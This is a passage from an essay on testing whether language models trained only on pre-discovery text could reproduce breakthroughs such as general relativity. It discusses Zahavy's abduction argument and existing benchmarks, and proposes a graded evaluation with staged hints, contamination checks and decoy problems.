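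Relativity shows how subtle the judgement can be. If one clock moves past another at speed v, the time t′ in the moving frame is

t′ = (t − vx/c²)/√(1 − v²/c²),

where t and x are the time and place of an event for the observer at rest and c is the speed of light. Lorentz had published this transformation before Einstein did. But as Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, recounts, earlier physicists treated t′ as a fictitious time that made the calculations work, and Einstein said that it was simply time. A vintage model could write the equation correctly by copying Lorentz. To earn credit for special relativity, it would have to draw the conclusion that Lorentz didn't, for example that a traveller's clock really does fall behind.

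### Whether relativity needed a leap

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks no language model could pass the test for general relativity, however large or well trained. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning, following the philosopher Charles Peirce. Deduction applies a known rule, as when an astronomer uses Newton's law to calculate where a planet will be. Induction finds a rule in many examples. Abduction invents a cause that would explain a surprising fact. He argues that language models are good at induction and are quickly getting better at deduction, but that discovery on Einstein's level depends on abduction.

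General relativity is a good case for him because hardly any data showed a need for it. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that objects of different mass fall at the same rate, as Newton's theory assumes. The only known anomaly was that Mercury's orbit turns 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers suspected that the cause was an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan. This was a sensible guess, since they had found Neptune in 1846 by the same reasoning.

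Zahavy argues against the view that discovery is a form of compression, in which the best theory is the shortest program that accounts for the data. The history of Mercury's orbit supports him. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that the orbit could be explained if gravity weakened in proportion to distance raised to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2. Changing that number is far shorter than rebuilding the theory of space and time, and it fit the data of the day about as well. Training a model to predict those data would do little to push it toward a new theory, just as training did little to push the orbit network toward Newton's law.

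According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that language models can do ordinary abduction, such as matching a patient's symptoms to a known disease, but he thinks they can't invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words. He believes Einstein did so by imagining physical situations and what they would feel like, and that an AI would need a realistic simulation of the physical world to do the same.

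This argument is incomplete because a theory can conflict with another theory as well as with observations. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly across any distance, but under special relativity no influence can travel faster than light. By 1905, anyone who had read about both could see without new measurements that at least one of the theories had to change. A language model might be good at finding such contradictions between texts. Several physicists noticed this one, and Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that removed it but predicted Mercury's orbit incorrectly.

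Nordström's theory also shows that the contradiction wasn't enough to lead people to the right answer, which supports Zahavy's point about the leap. His explanation of how Einstein made it is weaker. The idea that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight can be stated in one sentence, and many books from before 1905 describe falls, swings and lifts. A model might connect these descriptions with the equal fall of all objects without ever having felt anything. Zahavy calls his paper a position paper, and one historical case can't establish that language models are "structurally incapable" of such a step. Researchers could test his proposal by training two vintage models, giving one of them a physical simulator, and checking whether that model does better on discoveries that began with a thought experiment.

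Hassabis's cutoff of 1911 would not test Zahavy's claim very well. In 1907 Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, and in June 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. A corpus that ran to the end of 1911 and included German journals would already contain this leap. The model would still have to find the mathematics of curved space and time, which took Einstein four more years, but Zahavy concedes that a language model could probably derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions. To test whether a model could make the leap, the text would have to stop in 1906. But an English-only corpus like talkie's would lack many of the papers that Einstein built on.

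### What a result would show at each size

A model the size of GPT-1900 can't yet do school science, so we learn nothing if it fails to make a later discovery. Success would be so surprising that the most likely explanation would be that later text had leaked into the training data or that the judge was too generous. The same is broadly true of testing talkie on relativity, although talkie might manage discoveries that took a competent engineer a week.

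A model trained only on older text would have to be as capable as the original ChatGPT before its failure to make discoveries was informative. Even then, we shouldn't expect it to come up with relativity, since models of that level trained on the whole web weren't known for discoveries either. A model that could explain all the physics in its corpus but never went even slightly beyond it would count against the prediction argument.

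Nobody can build a vintage model on the scale of today's best systems, because a trillion tokens of old text is less than a tenth of what Llama 3 trained on. If models need that much text before they can make major discoveries, the Einstein test can't show that they do. Reward training might make up part of the difference. Developers could train a vintage model on old mathematics problems with checkable answers, without adding modern text, and see whether it went further than the same model without that training. This comparison would separate the experience argument from the prediction argument better than any test of current systems can.

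Later cutoffs also provide more text. Researchers in finance have trained families of models with a cutoff in each year from 2000 to 2024, on about 100 billion tokens per year, though the largest has only 4 billion parameters. Most recent text was digital from the start, so scanning errors are rare, and there have been plenty of discoveries since 2000.

*InquiTree* (2026) tests existing models by giving AI agents research problems based on 30 published papers and comparing their performance on papers from before and after each model's cutoff. The agents did worse on the later papers, which *InquiTree* takes as evidence that much of their apparent skill at discovery comes from what they have already read. The earlier and later papers may also differ in difficulty, so the best evidence would come from testing two models on the same paper, published before one model's cutoff and after the other's.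 This approach can test much stronger models than talkie, but only on discoveries so recent that nobody yet knows how important they are.

*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, still uses the famous discoveries but disguises each as a puzzle without the technical terms of its field. A strong model may recognise the discovery anyway. Whoever writes the puzzle has also already identified the problem for the model, and identifying the problem was much of Einstein's work.

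### A graded test

A single question about relativity gives only a pass or a fail, and every model will fail it for years. Researchers would learn far more by testing models on several hundred smaller discoveries, provided they choose the discoveries by a fixed rule before testing any model.

The three later inventions that Levine and colleagues suggest for talkie differ in how much they depended on experiment. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers needed no new measurements, and Alonzo Church and Emil Post reached equivalent ideas independently at about the same time. Chester Carlson's photocopying process combined two effects that physicists already knew: some materials conduct electricity only when light falls on them, and powder clings to a charged surface. Igor Sikorsky's helicopter depended on building machines and testing whether they flew. A model that only reads has a fair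 chance at the first two and a poor one at the third. Counting the people who made a discovery independently, and the years it was possible before anyone made it, would give a rough measure of its difficulty that doesn't depend on the judges' taste.

The cutoff should come just before each discovery. A model trained on text ending in 1930 would lack Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness paper, on which Turing built, so it would have to make both discoveries to get credit for Turing's. Ranke-4B, a family of vintage models with several cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, is a first step toward this.

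Each discovery would then need two models of the same design and size, an earlier model trained on text from before the discovery and a later model trained on text that includes it. As in the weak-teacher experiments, researchers could measure the share of a gap that a model closes, in this case the gap between guessing and the later model's score. If guessing scores 25%, the earlier model 40% and the later model 85%, the earlier model has closed 15 of the 60 points, or a quarter of the gap. If the later model does no better than guessing, the models are too weak for the test, and the result should count as missing rather than as a failure.

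The researchers could detect leaks by adding questions whose answers nobody could have worked out before the cutoff, such as which horse won a certain race after it. On 200 such questions with four options each, a model trained without leaked text should get about 50 right. If it gets 70, its training data almost certainly includes some later text. That would be a reason to search the corpus again, although the leaked text may not mention the discoveries.

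The model should get hints in fixed stages, starting with only the name of a field, then the puzzling observation, then the assumption that has to be abandoned. Wolf wants to reward models for making general proposals from tiny hints, and the stage at which a model succeeds would measure this ability. A model that came up with the photocopier from the words "copying documents" would have done much more than one that had to be told about light and charged powder.

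The model should also have to choose its best answer before anyone reads the rest. Judges would score that answer against criteria written in advance, without knowing whether it came from the earlier model, the later one or a scientist of the time. Some problems should have no discovery behind them, such as an anomaly caused by a faulty instrument. A model that proposed a revolution in physics for every puzzle would eventually be right about the photoelectric effect, and these problems would test whether it also proposes new physics where none is needed. N-rays could be one of them. The physicist René Blondlot announced this supposed new kind of radiation in 1903, and dozens of other scientists then reported seeing it, but it didn't exist.
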